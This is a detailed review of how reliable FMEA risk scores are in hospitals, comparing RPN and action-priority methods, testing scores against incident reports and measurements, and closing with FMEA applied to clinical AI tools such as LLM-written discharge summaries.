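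Rangel and colleagues had no single agreed score, so they combined the nine sets in three ways. The first was a plain average. The worst-case method took the highest O, S and D that anyone had given, and the severity-focused method took the lowest O, the highest S and the average D. They then selected failures under two rules. One selected failures with a high or medium AP. The other was the TG-100 rule, which they applied by selecting failures in the top quarter of RPNs plus any with a severity of 8 or more.

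| Scores | Selected by AP | Top quarter of RPNs | Added for severity | Selected by the RPN rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Worst-case | 38 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Severity-focused | 7 | 16 | 14 | 30 |

Rangel and colleagues conclude that AP appeared less sensitive to variability in scoring. Between average and worst-case scores, the AP list grew almost fivefold while the RPN list grew by a quarter, which suggests the opposite, but the comparison is unfair to AP. Part of the RPN rule selects 25% of the 63 failure modes, which is 15 or 16 whatever the scores, so only the severity part can change the count much.

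In this comparison, switching from average to worst-case scores clearly changed the AP list more than the RPN list. All eight failures that AP selected on average scores were also on its worst-case list, but 30 others joined them, giving a Jaccard index of 8/38, or 0.21. The top quarter of RPNs exchanged only two of its 15 failures, for an index of 13/17, or 0.76. The severity part of the RPN list could not lose any failures, because a failure with an average severity of 8 must have a highest severity of at least 8. The two full RPN lists therefore shared at least 22 failures, and their index was between 0.69 and 0.80.

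AP's fixed limits explain much of that sensitivity. Worst-case scoring raises almost every score, and the highest RPN rose from 200 to 378. A fixed RPN cut-off of 125 would probably also have selected many more failures. A general rise does not by itself change which failures are in the top quarter, because that depends only on their order.

Worst-case scoring is also an extreme test, because it combines the most pessimistic answers of different people. Two ordinary assessors might differ by a point or so on each scale, and some of these differences can leave the AP unchanged because it groups scores into bands. If two assessors made random one-point errors on the earlier failure's scores of 8, 4 and 5, they would disagree 20% of the time about whether its AP is at least medium, compared with 35% for an RPN limit of 125.

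AP does worse for other failures. The injection into the wrong patient scored 8, 3 and 4, which is close to the edge of several bands. With the same one-point errors, two assessors would disagree 49% of the time about whether AP selects it, compared with 35% for the RPN limit. Both methods have borderline cases, but they are different failures.

Rangel and colleagues chose the severity-focused scores for their main comparison after seeing the results for all three sets of scores. One reason was that the two methods agreed well on those scores, and all seven failures that AP selected were also on the RPN list. With worst-case scores, AP selected 38 failures and the RPN rule selected 30, so at least eight of AP's choices were missing from the RPN list.

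The seven failures are also surprising for a method that gives severity the most weight. Twelve of the 63 failures had a severity of 9, but AP selected only one of them. It left out the treatment machine colliding with a patient and the use of the wrong version of a treatment plan. This is partly because the severity-focused scores use the lowest occurrence score from any of the nine physicists, and the AP table gives low priority to any failure with an occurrence of 1, however severe. One physicist who scores occurrence as 1 can therefore remove a very serious failure from the list, even though Rangel and colleagues chose these scores to draw attention to rare but serious failures.

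There is a reasonable case for a shorter list. Five of the failures that the RPN rule selected only for their severity had RPNs below 27, because the physicists thought them very rare and easy to detect. A hospital with little time might prefer to work on something else. But that choice relies on the detectability scores, which the physicists agreed on least.

AP has a clearer advantage when the list of failures changes. Suppose a team adds 17 trivial failures to a list of 46. The top quarter grows from 11 or 12 failures to 15 or 16, so about four of the original failures become "high-risk" even though nobody has rescored them. A failure's AP depends only on its own scores, so additions to the list cannot change it. Rangel and colleagues also report that selecting failures with the RPN took more than twice as long as with AP.

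A more direct test of their claim would apply both rules to each physicist's own scores. That would give nine AP lists and nine RPN lists, with 36 pairs of physicists to compare under each rule. The test would need no new scoring, because the group kept all nine sets of scores and never forced a consensus.

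## Whether the scores match the incidents that occur

Assessors who agree with one another can still be wrong, and two teams can miss the same failure. Neither of the London teams that analysed vancomycin and gentamicin listed omitted doses, although the hospitals' incident database held several reports of them. In Shebl's thesis, an outside consultant who reviewed team 2's worksheet could not think of any missing risks either.

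### Two antibiotics in London

Shebl and colleagues searched that database for reports about the two antibiotics from January 2006 to January 2009. They found 52, of which 22 fell within the scope of the analysis. The teams had foreseen the types of incident described in 13 of the 22. Of the other nine reports, seven were about omitted doses and two were about the wrong route being written on the drug chart.

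The teams also gave higher scores than the staff who reported the incidents. Reporters classed every matched incident as "no harm" or "minor harm", while most of the teams' severity scores were between 5 and 7, on a scale where 6 is a minor injury and 8 a major one. Most reporters expected the incident to recur about once a year, but the teams mostly expected the same failures at least once a month.

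The gap in severity does not show that the teams were wrong, because a reporter knows how the incident ended. If a pharmacist spots a large overdose before the nurse gives it, the reporter will record "no harm", but the failure should still get a high severity score.

The paper seems to have printed p-values as the correlations between the teams' scores and the reporters' ratings. It gives correlations of 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability, and states that neither was significant. But a correlation of 0.77 would be strong agreement, and clearly significant with the 13 pairs of ratings reported in Shebl's thesis. The thesis gives the correlations as −0.17 for severity (p = 0.417) and −0.09 for probability (p = 0.766).

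The thesis figures show no sign of agreement, but they are weak evidence of disagreement. With 13 pairs, the true correlation for probability could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The severity comparison was unlikely to show a correlation because the reporters used only two of the five categories.

The outside review of the worksheets was even smaller. Shebl invited 56 clinicians and managers to comment, but only the three consultants replied. The one who noticed that team 1 had left out the timing of doses and blood samples also said that checks of allergies, weight and age were missing, and thought that some failures deserved a much higher priority. Another questioned where the scoring scales came from. With only three replies, and none from a nurse or pharmacist, the review could identify omissions but could not confirm that a list was complete.

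### Three radiotherapy departments

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, studied the planning of stereotactic body radiotherapy, which delivers a few large, precise doses. A team of doctors, physicists, treatment planners and IT staff listed 63 failure modes. Yang and colleagues compared the list with 33 near misses from the department's incident system, which had been running for two and a half years. The team had foreseen 20 of the near misses but not the other 13.

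The paper reports that FMEA missed 13 of the 76 failures on the combined list, or 17%. But 43 of those 76 had never appeared in an incident report. Of the 33 that staff had reported, FMEA missed 13, or 39%.

The missed events were less severe than the failures on the team's list (p = 0.02), and their RPNs were in the lower half. This is reassuring, although an earlier conference abstract on the study, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), puts the RPNs in the middle half. It also reports that the incident system had rated three of the 13 as severe or critical.

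At a cancer centre in north-west England, a team of seven listed 36 failure modes in lung radiotherapy. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, compared this list with 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years, during which the centre treated 750 lung radiotherapy patients. The team had not foreseen 13 of the incidents. Six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and two were missed weekly images. In another, nobody told a patient that the aim of treatment had changed, and in the last, a software fault produced an unusable plan.

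The team's discussions had focused on actions that staff take wrongly and had overlooked those they take late or not at all. Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest that scoring may encourage this, because a delay or a missed conversation often has no measurable physical effect. They propose that teams also ask what ensures that each step happens. The omitted doses in London fit this pattern. People who work through a process map asking how each step could go wrong can easily assume that the step happens.

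A newer comparison comes from the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, linked a reporting system to an existing FMEA. Staff saw the known failure modes as buttons on a screen, and either pressed one or opened a new issue. They submitted 304 reports in 15 months, most of them about inconveniences. The FMEA had foreseen five of the six adverse events, but only 17 of the 31 relevant near misses. (Kornek and colleagues call this similar to the earlier result of Yang and colleagues, but mistakenly give 13 as the number of near misses foreseen there.)

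The Erlangen team used the reports to add 16 failure modes to the original 23. The added modes did not have lower RPNs than the original ones (p = 0.954), unlike the missed events in the two earlier studies. The highest RPN among the added modes was 320, for creating a second record for a previously treated patient, which could hide the earlier radiation dose. Staff reported this seven times. The difference between the studies may come partly from selection, since the Erlangen team did not turn reports of negligible effects into failure modes.

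| Process | Failure modes listed | Period of reports | Events compared | Foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two antibiotics, London | 83 (both teams) | 3 years | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Stereotactic body radiotherapy planning | 63 | 2.5 years | 33 | 20 (61%) |
| Lung radiotherapy, England | 36 | 2 years | 38 | 25 (66%) |
| External beam radiotherapy, Erlangen | 23 | 15 months | 37 | 22 (59%) |

The shares are very close, although the longest list has more than three times as many entries as the shortest. One likely reason is that shorter lists have broader entries. The English centre had a single entry for an undeliverable plan, which could match incidents with several causes. A team can therefore raise its share by describing possible failures more broadly, without foreseeing any more of them.

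The comparisons may also make FMEA look more accurate than it is. Yang and colleagues used past reports, so team members could have remembered some of the incidents when they listed possible failures. In Erlangen the reports came after the list, but the buttons made it easy to file an incident under a failure already on the list.

### What incident reports leave out

Defenders of FMEA can reply that incident reports are a poor test of its scores, and the evidence on reporting supports them. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which a hospital's reporting system captured about 6% of the adverse events found by reviewing patient records. In another, voluntary reports captured only 1% of prescribing errors. Nurses gave higher estimates, saying that staff report between 25% and 63% of medication errors.

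How accurate the same score appears depends on which of these reporting rates is used. Both London teams expected somebody to prescribe the wrong dose about once a week, or roughly 156 times in three years. The database held two reports of this error. If staff report 1% of these errors, two reports imply about 200 errors, and the teams were nearly right. If staff report 25% to 63%, two reports imply three to eight errors, and the teams' estimate was at least 19 times too high.

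Who reports also affects what the records contain. Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* that nursing staff file most reports in children's hospitals, and that fear of personal consequences, guilt and lack of time discourage reporting. At the English cancer centre, physicists and radiographers filed all 38 reports, so mistakes that only a doctor would notice may be missing.

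Incident records are especially poor for testing detectability scores, because staff can report only what they notice. Shebl argues that the London teams set these scores too high, since staff had detected the incidents they reported. But a failure that goes unnoticed nine times out of ten will still be noticed and reported some of the time. At the English centre, the three failure modes with the highest RPNs all had a detectability score of 10. For one of them, overriding a failed dose check, the team could not name any way of detecting the error. If the team was right, few such errors will be reported, and the high score could look mistaken as a result.

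Because staff underreport, a count of reports can show that an occurrence score is too low but not that it is too high, so Kornek and colleagues used reports only to raise scores. They had enough reports to correct one of the 23 original scores, the one for missing or wrongly outlined organs. Staff reported this failure 68 times, so its score rose from 3 (several times a year) to 4 (once a month), which increased the RPN by a third. Twelve of the 23 failure modes drew no reports. Some were probably very rare, but Kornek and colleagues could not tell whether the others were under control or just unreported.

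The same reasoning casts doubt on Gilmore and Rowbottom's suggestion that their team's occurrence scores were probably too high. The team gave wrong imaging tolerances an occurrence score of 3, which on the TG-100 scale means about one case in 2,000. Staff reported four cases among 750 patients, or one in 188, more than ten times as often. The other four of the five most reported failures also occurred at least four times as often as their scores imply, even without counting unreported cases.

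Incident records are least useful for rare catastrophes, which are a major reason for doing an FMEA. The English team assigned an occurrence score of 2, or about one case in 5,000, to treating the wrong patient. With 375 lung patients a year, the centre would need about 40 years of perfect records for a 95% chance of seeing one case. None of its 38 reported incidents harmed a patient, so the comparison mainly tested whether the team could foresee minor failures.

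Underreporting is a better defence of the scores than of the omissions. It can explain why a listed failure appears in the records less often than the team expected, or not at all, but not why teams failed to list events that staff did report. It also suggests that teams overlooked other failures that nobody reported.

### Measuring the failures directly

Shebl avoided some of these problems by measuring how often failures happened. Over 26 days in 2008, she collected data on 221 blood tests for the two antibiotics from 109 patients at one of the London hospitals. She followed the abnormal results to the wards and compared the frequencies of five failures with the teams' scores.

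| Failure | Teams' estimates | Measured frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory does not phone the ward about a toxic level | 50% or more | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Handwritten request form lacks necessary details | 50% or more; 12.5% | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| Doctor does not see the result | 5%; 12.5% | 9 of 68 (13%) |
| Nobody acts on an abnormal result | 0.007%; 12.5% | 3 of 45 (7%) |
| Drug chart lacks monitoring instructions | 0.007% | 10 of 68 (15%) |

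Shebl judged the estimates against a standard proposed by Kirwan, a human reliability researcher, that estimates should fall within a factor of three of the true value. By her own figures, six of the eight estimates met this standard, although she concluded that none did. The other two, both from team 1, were too low by factors of about 1,000 and 2,200, and underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error. The rank correlation between estimates and measurements was 0.50, which is not significant with so few pairs (p = 0.113).

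Some of the measurements are indirect. Shebl assumed that a doctor had not seen a result unless someone had written it on the drug chart, but the doctor could have read it on a computer. The three abnormal results that nobody acted on all came from one patient, who kept receiving vancomycin for five days before doctors diagnosed kidney failure. The laboratory had also introduced new machines and electronic request forms since the teams met, which removed some of the failures Shebl had planned to measure.

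Another problem was that the scoring scale defined each occurrence score in two ways. A score of 8 meant either one in eight events or once a week. The patients in the study had about 60 blood tests a week, so a failure in one of every eight tests would happen seven or eight times a week. Two assessors who agreed on how often a failure happened could therefore give it different scores, depending on which definition they used.

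Earlier audits at the London hospitals suggest that wrong doses were far more common than the incident reports imply. In three audits between 2002 and 2006, 41 of 70 patients received an inappropriate starting dose of one of the antibiotics. Both teams had scored a wrong dose at 8, which looks too low compared with the audits, though it looked far too high compared with the two incident reports. Shebl did not compare the audits with individual scores, because several of the listed failures could lead to a wrong starting dose.

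### What a fair test would need

To test occurrence scores fairly, researchers would define what counts as one event and record the team's scores before collecting data. They would then count failures by observation, audit or database search, before the process changes. Kornek and colleagues suggest automatic searches, for example of how often doctors finish their outlines on time. Such searches count successes as well as failures, so they could also show that a score is too high.

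Severity and detectability scores need different methods of checking. To check severity scores, clinicians who don't know the team's score or the outcome could judge how much harm the incident might have caused. To check detectability scores, researchers could plant errors in test cases and count how many the staff catch.

The test would also need more failures than the London comparisons had. A study needs about 30 pairs of scores and measurements to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Testing the scores for rare catastrophes would require pooling records from many hospitals with similar processes.

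A hospital would also want to know whether FMEA predicts failures better than a cheaper method, such as ranking them by last year's incident reports, and whether acting on its results makes care safer. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues note that FMEA studies usually recommend corrective actions but seldom report a reduction in failures.

Shebl and colleagues object that collecting objective data on every failure would be impractical and expensive, and would remove the simplicity that makes FMEA attractive. That is true for a hospital team doing a routine analysis, but a researcher testing the method could collect data on a random sample of the failures on the worksheet. The sample should include low-ranked failures, because checking only the top-ranked ones would not reveal serious failures that the team had ranked too low.

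## Whether to repair the scores or stop relying on them

Most hospitals will never measure how often their listed failures happen, so they have to decide how much to rely on scores that another team might not reproduce. In *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) advise against using FMEA scores to set priorities, but they value the team's mapping of the process. Radiotherapy departments that follow TG-100 keep the scores as a rough guide. Others, many also in radiotherapy, want to standardise the scales, the training and the lists of failures.

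### The case for dropping the numbers

Dean Franklin and colleagues object to the time it takes to produce the scores as well as to their quality. They found ten published healthcare studies that reported the number of meetings. The average was eight meetings of about an hour and a half each. Another set of 26 studies reported the number of participants, which also averaged eight. Eight people attending eight meetings of 1.5 hours would use about 96 hours of staff time per analysis.

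This is a rough figure, because the two averages come from different sets of studies and cover wide ranges (2 to 19 meetings and 2 to 22 people). It also leaves out work between meetings. Other sources suggest that it is about right for a conventional FMEA. *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) recommends 10 to 15 hours of meetings for a team's first, narrowly defined analysis, which is 80 to 120 staff hours for a team of eight. *A streamlined failure mode and effects analysis* reports a quicker version that took 55 staff hours in total, with a core group of seven who met four times for an hour. Those meetings account for only about half of the total, and members found 30 of the 52 failure modes on take-home worksheets.

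Dean Franklin and colleagues regard scoring as the weakest and most time-consuming part of the method, although they do not break down the 96 hours by stage. They propose "failure mapping and corrective action" instead. A team would still map the process and identify failures, but would then choose what to fix through discussion, using existing data and a few simple rules. For example, it could start where patients would notice the most difference, or with the most common failures if it has good data on them. They cite psychological research in which rules of thumb did as well as or better than complex analysis, and present the proposal as an idea for further research.

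The proposal still relies on teams to identify failures, which is also unreliable. In her thesis, Shebl concluded that the London teams mapped the process reliably but did not identify failures reliably, and the Jaccard index of their lists was only 0.20. Two teams that stopped scoring could therefore still choose different things to fix. The simple rules also require the same kinds of judgement as the scores, because a team cannot decide where patients would notice the most difference without estimating how bad each failure is and how often it happens. Not writing those estimates down saves time and avoids false precision, but it doesn't make them more repeatable, and it makes disagreement harder to see.

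### What hospital staff valued and distrusted

Between 2004 and 2008, 24 British hospitals used FMEA in a national programme called the Safer Patients Initiative. In *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis: views of hospital staff in the UK*, Shebl, Franklin and colleagues (2012) analysed interviews with 21 people who led the programme's work on medicines (20 pharmacists and one nurse). Most spoke well of FMEA, especially its structure and how it brought different professions together. In Shebl's thesis, which gives a longer account, one director of pharmacy found that FMEA got senior managers to listen to pharmacists' concerns about risk, and a chief pharmacist liked that it turned attention from blaming people to finding flaws in the process. Seven of the hospital trusts chose to carry out more than one FMEA.

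The interviewees had more doubts about the numbers. One director of pharmacy called the scores "a hindrance rather than anything else". Several thought only the original team could rescore a process, because different people would give different answers. At one trust, staff objected that the scoring was invalid, and the chief pharmacist ended up scoring everything alone.

These interviews probably make FMEA look more popular than it was. The researchers interviewed the people in charge, who had not always taken part in the analysis. At three trusts, the lead was content with the method while other staff questioned it. The interviews also covered the whole programme, so they did not explore opinions of FMEA in depth.

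At 13 of the 21 trusts, the leads treated a lower RPN as the aim of the exercise and the sign of its success. Some mentioned a target of halving the total, and one mentioned a 75% cut. Small changes in judgement can produce most of such a fall. Lowering all three scores by one point cuts the RPN of a failure rated 8, 4 and 5 by 47.5%. A team that has just worked hard on a process could easily become that much more optimistic. One clinical pharmacy manager acknowledged this risk, saying that the people who rescored the process had also set it up and all expected the score to fall.

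The published study warns against this use of the RPN. In a passage Westgard quotes in *Pop Quiz*, it points out that a change of team or scoring method can also alter the RPN, and that a numerical target can draw attention away from patients.

### The case for keeping them as a guide

In the TG-100 report, Huq and colleagues call the RPN a "relative surrogate metric" for risk, which directs attention to the failures that most need it, and they accept that the analysis remains subjective. The separate scores can also guide the choice of remedy. A failure with a high D may need a better check, while one with a high O may need a change to the step itself.

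They add that measures designed for high-ranking failures often deal with low-ranking ones too, so the exact order matters less than it seems. On the insulin ward, scanning patients' wristbands could prevent both an injection into the wrong patient and a glucose reading entered in the wrong chart, so two teams that ranked these failures differently could still buy the same scanner.

This is a good argument for using the scores to decide where to add protection. But TG-100 also hoped to free up staff time by cutting back checks that achieve little, which requires a department to trust low scores. Huq and colleagues warn departments against sudden, major changes and advise them to consult experts before removing any quality check.

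Published analyses give little sign that departments use FMEA in this way. The *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies and found none that discussed removing a measure aimed at a low-ranking failure. Most of the recommended measures added work, with 62% of the studies proposing new or changed procedures and 54% proposing checks. The review suggests that teams may have scored the process with its existing checks in place, which hides what each check contributes, or that their analyses may have been too coarse. Departments may also not trust a low score enough to remove a check.

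### Why published scores cannot be pooled

The same review shows that radiotherapy teams do not share a common method. Most studies scored from 1 to 10, but some used four- or five-point scales, and a few used a table of severity against likelihood. Some teams agreed on scores by discussion, while others surveyed their members and analysed the answers. Of the 16 studies with a severity cut-off, six selected failures scoring above 7 and four selected those scoring above 8, so a failure with a severity of 8 would meet the cut-off in the first group but not in the second.

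A few studies put the three scores side by side to form one number instead of multiplying them. This effectively ranks failures by severity. On the insulin ward, the tenfold dose becomes 936 and comes first, while the late meal becomes 595 and drops from first place to last.

The review collected 579 high-risk failure modes from these studies, and 457 of them had at least some of their individual scores reported. It warns against analysing these scores, and that warning would still apply if every department adopted the same scales. Occurrence and detectability depend on how each department works, so an average across 20 hospitals would not describe the risk at any of them.

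Three Brazilian centres in the review analysed the same type of treatment with the TG-100 scales and the same RPN cut-off. One listed 135 failures, 22 of them high-risk, and another listed 146, of which 110 were high-risk. (The third centre's figures must contain an error, since they show 115 high-risk failures out of 104.) As with the children's hospitals, such counts are not a fair comparison of safety.

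### Better scales and better training

A German working group has tried to standardise the whole procedure. *Systematizing the risk management process in clinical radiotherapy practice* describes how up to nine medical physicists met weekly for three years to write recommendations for departments of all sizes. They agreed on the procedure, but still ranked the risks in their example, a breast cancer treatment, in three ways: with a risk matrix, the RPN and action priority (AP).

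Huq and colleagues found that overly specific severity descriptions were harder to use because clinical situations vary so much, so they settled on broad categories. A "wrong" dose, roughly 5–10% away from the standard, has a severity of 5 to 8, and a "very wrong" one, about 10–20% away, has a severity of 9 or 10. Their severity cut-off is 8, which falls inside the "wrong" category and has no description of its own. Two assessors can therefore agree that a dose would be wrong and potentially cause serious toxicity, yet one scores it 7 and the other 8, and only the 8 is high enough to put it on the list. Moving the cut-off to the boundary between two descriptions would remove this problem without making the wording more detailed.

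The university hospital in Erlangen uses a different scale, which Kornek and Bert reproduce. It ties the upper severity scores to the five standard grades of side effects and bases occurrence scores on how often a failure happens in a given period, with 4 for once a month and 6 for once a week. Staff can probably remember monthly events more easily than they can estimate a rate of 0.1%. But a department with four times as many patients will score higher even if its error rate is the same. Kornek and Bert did not measure whether staff agree more closely on this scale. Clearer wording may have helped the Ontario physicists agree, but their discussions may also have helped.

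Kornek and Bert also propose a replacement for the AP table that departments can adapt to their own scales. It adds the three scores after giving each a weight. The weights that best reproduced the workload of the original table in their simulation were:

y = 1.34 × S + 1.20 × O + 0.46 × D

With this formula, a one-point disagreement about severity always changes the result by 1.34, whereas its effect on an RPN depends on the other two scores. The department still has to choose the limit for high priority. On the insulin ward, the wrong prescription and the tenfold dose both come to 18.42, which is medium priority under the general limit of 19.2 but high under the limit of 18 that Kornek and Bert chose for their own department. The formula makes that choice visible, but it still treats ranks as evenly spaced quantities.

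Training could help with misunderstandings, such as giving a low detectability score to a failure that is hard to detect, and it is clearly needed. Kornek and Bert cite a German survey in which 80% of the responding radiotherapy institutions rated their knowledge of risk management as "satisfying" or worse. In the British interviews, most of the leads who discussed their training had needed to look for more information. One pharmacist had taught the method to a doctor, a nurse and another pharmacist but was unsure how well the teaching had worked.

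Hands-on courses exist, such as the one on a robotic radiotherapy machine described in *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*. But a physicist cannot learn from training in the method what therapists see on their screens during treatment. The Pittsburgh assessors discussed the scoring guidelines in detail beforehand and still differed widely. A direct test of training would be to train a random half of the assessors and compare agreement within the two halves. The test should include some failures whose frequencies are known, because agreement could also increase if everyone learns to make the same mistake.

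### Shared lists of failure modes

Hospitals already borrow each other's analyses. A nurse in the British interviews said her team had adapted an FMEA sent by another trust. Two recent projects do this more systematically for radiotherapy. Kornek and Bert compiled a template from published analyses and incident reports. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* (Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues, 2026) describes i-SART, an online database with a form for adding failures and a chatbot for discussing them.

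| | Template (Kornek and Bert) | i-SART (Sarchosoglou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | 33 publications, plus error and incident reports | 10 analyses, two of them unpublished |
| Failure modes collected | Over 1,400 | 728 |
| Failure modes after merging and selection | 75 | 419 |
| Scores shown | None | Severity only, in four levels |
| What the researchers tested | Ranking methods, in a simulation that did not use the template | Users' opinions, in a survey of 51 professionals, and the chatbot's answers |
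| Agreement between assessors or teams | Not measured | Not measured |

Besides brainstorming, Kornek and Bert wrote down what each step is supposed to achieve and then negated it. For example, if a treatment planner is supposed to select the correct method for calculating the dose, selecting the wrong one is a possible cause of failure. They argue that this makes finding failures a matter of logic, so the result depends less on the team's experience. This is plausible, but they did not have two teams try it, and the template has not been clinically validated.

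In the i-SART survey, professionals rated the tool favourably, including a median of 4 out of 5 for ease of use. These ratings do not show that professionals found more failures with it or agreed more often.

Both projects leave out the scores that depend most on local conditions. Kornek and Bert left severity, occurrence and detectability blank because they expect each team to score them differently. Sarchosoglou and colleagues show severity but hide the other two because the data are limited and inconsistent. The *Systematic review* advises against reusing even severity scores. They transfer between hospitals better than the other two if everyone scores the harm an undetected failure would cause. But severity still depends on the treatment, so a hospital should treat a reused score as a suggestion.

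A shared list can help a team notice failures it would otherwise overlook. If the London teams had started with a list that included omitted doses, they would at least have had to consider them. But a ward cannot learn from any list how often its own nurses draw up ten times the intended dose, or whether the second nurse's check works at night.

Shared lists can also spread the same gaps to every hospital that uses them. Kornek and Bert assumed that staff carry out every step, and deliberately excluded failures such as imaging that does not take place. They recommend checklists for skipped steps, which earlier teams tended to miss. A department that used the template without a checklist would have the same gap.

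Kornek and Bert also reviewed at most the ten highest-ranked failures from each publication, which they acknowledge may have left out some serious ones. Their selection therefore depended partly on RPNs, although the template is meant to work without them.

The template and i-SART cannot fully confirm each other either, because they share at least three published sources. One is the English analysis of lung radiotherapy, which also had gaps. Comparing a list with independent records is a better safeguard. According to *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*, an American task group compared its list, written for physicists' checks of treatment plans, with national and international error databases. Local knowledge also helps. Users of i-SART submitted 14 more failures during its evaluation, several of them new to the database, such as scheduling two kinds of radiotherapy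 on the same day.

When teams start from a shared list, a high overlap between their results is weaker evidence of agreement. If each London team had received the same 75 extra failures and kept them all, their lists would have had 92 of 158 failures in common. The Jaccard index would have risen from 0.20 to 0.58 without the teams finding anything new. A study of shared lists should report the overlap among the teams' own additions separately. For the same reason, a hospital may do better to brainstorm first and consult the shared list afterwards, even if this takes longer.

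### Which uses need repeatable numbers

A team that wants to learn how colleagues do their part of a process, or to find gaps between roles, doesn't need repeatable scores. Differing scores can be useful, because a therapist who gives a failure a 1 and a physicist who gives it a 6 have something specific to discuss. The team only has to keep each person's scores and treat them as opinions.

It is less clear whether teams should use scores to choose the first few problems to fix. For that, the scores need to separate serious failures from trivial ones, but the order within each group matters little. Nobody knows whether scoring does this better than discussion alone. Researchers could give several teams the same process map and list of failures, then ask half the teams to score the failures and the other half to choose by discussion. They could compare the hours spent, the overlap between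 teams' choices and, with enough follow-up, the number of errors. If scoring added hours without improving the choices, Dean Franklin and colleagues would be right to drop it.

Applying a fixed cut-off, comparing hospitals, and presenting a lower RPN as proof of improvement all depend heavily on repeatable numbers. To show improvement, a hospital would do better to count errors before and after the change.

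Removing a safety check needs the most reliable evidence, because a wrongly low score could leave patients unprotected, while a wrongly high one mainly wastes staff time. Huq and colleagues suggest reconsidering a check that never or very rarely finds a problem, which a department can establish by counting the problems it finds. But a check against a rare catastrophe will also find almost nothing for years, so a low count alone does not justify removing it.

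## Using FMEA to judge clinical AI tools

Hospitals have begun to apply FMEA to AI tools, such as software that marks suspected tumours on a scan or drafts a discharge summary. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) argue in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* that TG-100 already suits such tools. The tool becomes a step in the process map, with its own failure modes. Scoring those failures is harder because the team has little experience of them.

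### What a team knows about a new tool

A ward team can draw on years of near misses when it scores the risks of an insulin injection, but a team assessing a new AI tool has few or none. Incident reports may be slow to provide this evidence. In the Duke University white paper *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) point out that patients are often the first to notice harm but seldom see these tools in use. Staff may also report an event without mentioning that an AI tool contributed to it.

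Detectability is especially uncertain because it depends on how carefully clinicians check the tool's output. Mercolli and colleagues give an example in which an AI tool analyses a scan and a physician interprets the result. They score a faulty output from an unreliable model at O 3, S 8 and D 10, for an RPN of 240. The D of 10 assumes that no experienced specialist reviews the images, and they would lower it in a second round because physicians do review the output. They also give a D of 2 to physicians misreading a scan because of a faulty AI output. With that D, the RPN of the faulty output would be 48.

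On the TG-100 scale, a D of 2 is justified only if physicians catch 499 of every 500 faulty outputs. Joyce and colleagues warn that human review can miss errors because people tend to rely too much on automated results. Staff may check less carefully as the tool improves, because they will rarely find anything wrong.

The example also shows how easily scores can become inconsistent. Faulty outputs from an unreliable model have an O of 3, but misreadings caused by faulty outputs have an O of 6. Taken literally, these scores make the misreadings at least four times as common as the model errors that supposedly cause most of them. Mercolli and colleagues stress that their scores are illustrative, but a real team could make the same mistake.

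Scores for an AI tool can also go out of date as soon as the tool is updated. TORTUS, a company whose AI tool writes clinical notes, reports that refining its prompts and outputs cut major hallucinations (serious invented statements) by 75%. An occurrence score based on the earlier version would have been too high for the later one. An update can also make a tool worse.

AI tools have one large advantage for FMEA, because a hospital can often measure how frequently they fail. It can run a tool on hundreds of past cases before using it on a patient, whereas it cannot ask a nurse to draw up 3,000 test doses. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* reports such tests for six large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to a prompt. The tests covered difficult tasks, such as recognising rare diseases. Overall failure rates ranged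 from 7.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 to 30.4% for DeepSeek V3.1.

All six models would score 10 for occurrence on the TG-100 scale, which gives the same score to any rate above 5%. The scores would hide a fourfold difference in rates, so a hospital choosing between the models should compare the percentages. It also needs enough test cases. Gemini 3 Pro failed to identify risks caused by treatment in 6.1% of 33 evaluations. The 95% confidence interval is 1.7% to 19.6%, which covers occurrence scores from 8 to 10. The 33 evaluations came from only 11 cases, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. A hospital would need to check roughly 1,100 independent outputs to estimate a failure rate of about 3% to within one percentage point.

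### The Geneva framework for discharge summaries

Someone still has to decide what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) developed an FMECA framework to do this. Eight experts from several disciplines listed 14 failure modes for AI-written clinical summaries and adapted occurrence, severity and detectability into 5-point scales. Reviewers then applied the framework to 36 discharge summaries that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, had written from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals.

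The reviewers worked independently in two rounds and agreed more in the second. Bednarczyk and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate to substantial for identifying failures and good for scoring severity and detectability. The reviewers also found the framework easy to use, rating its usability 79.2 out of 100 on average.

On the verbal scale usually applied to kappa, "moderate to substantial" means anything from 0.41 to 0.80, and a "good" ICC can start at 0.60 or 0.75, depending on the scale. Even the lower values would compare well with most of the agreement researchers have found in conventional FMEAs. One likely reason is that the Geneva reviewers were assessing a finished text, whereas FMEA teams usually have to imagine failures that have not happened.

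Another hospital may not reach the same level of agreement. If the Geneva reviewers included members of the panel that wrote the framework, they already knew what each failure mode was meant to cover. Reviewers elsewhere would have only the written definitions, so their agreement on a first attempt would be closer to that of Geneva's first round than its second.

Raters can apply a well-written scale consistently even if they did not write it. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters used a colleague's four-level scale to judge suicide risk in 20 online posts. Their weighted kappas were between 0.938 and 0.957, and no two raters differed by more than one level on any post. But 20 posts is a small sample, and judging how serious a message is requires a narrower assessment than finding 14 kinds of failure in a summary.

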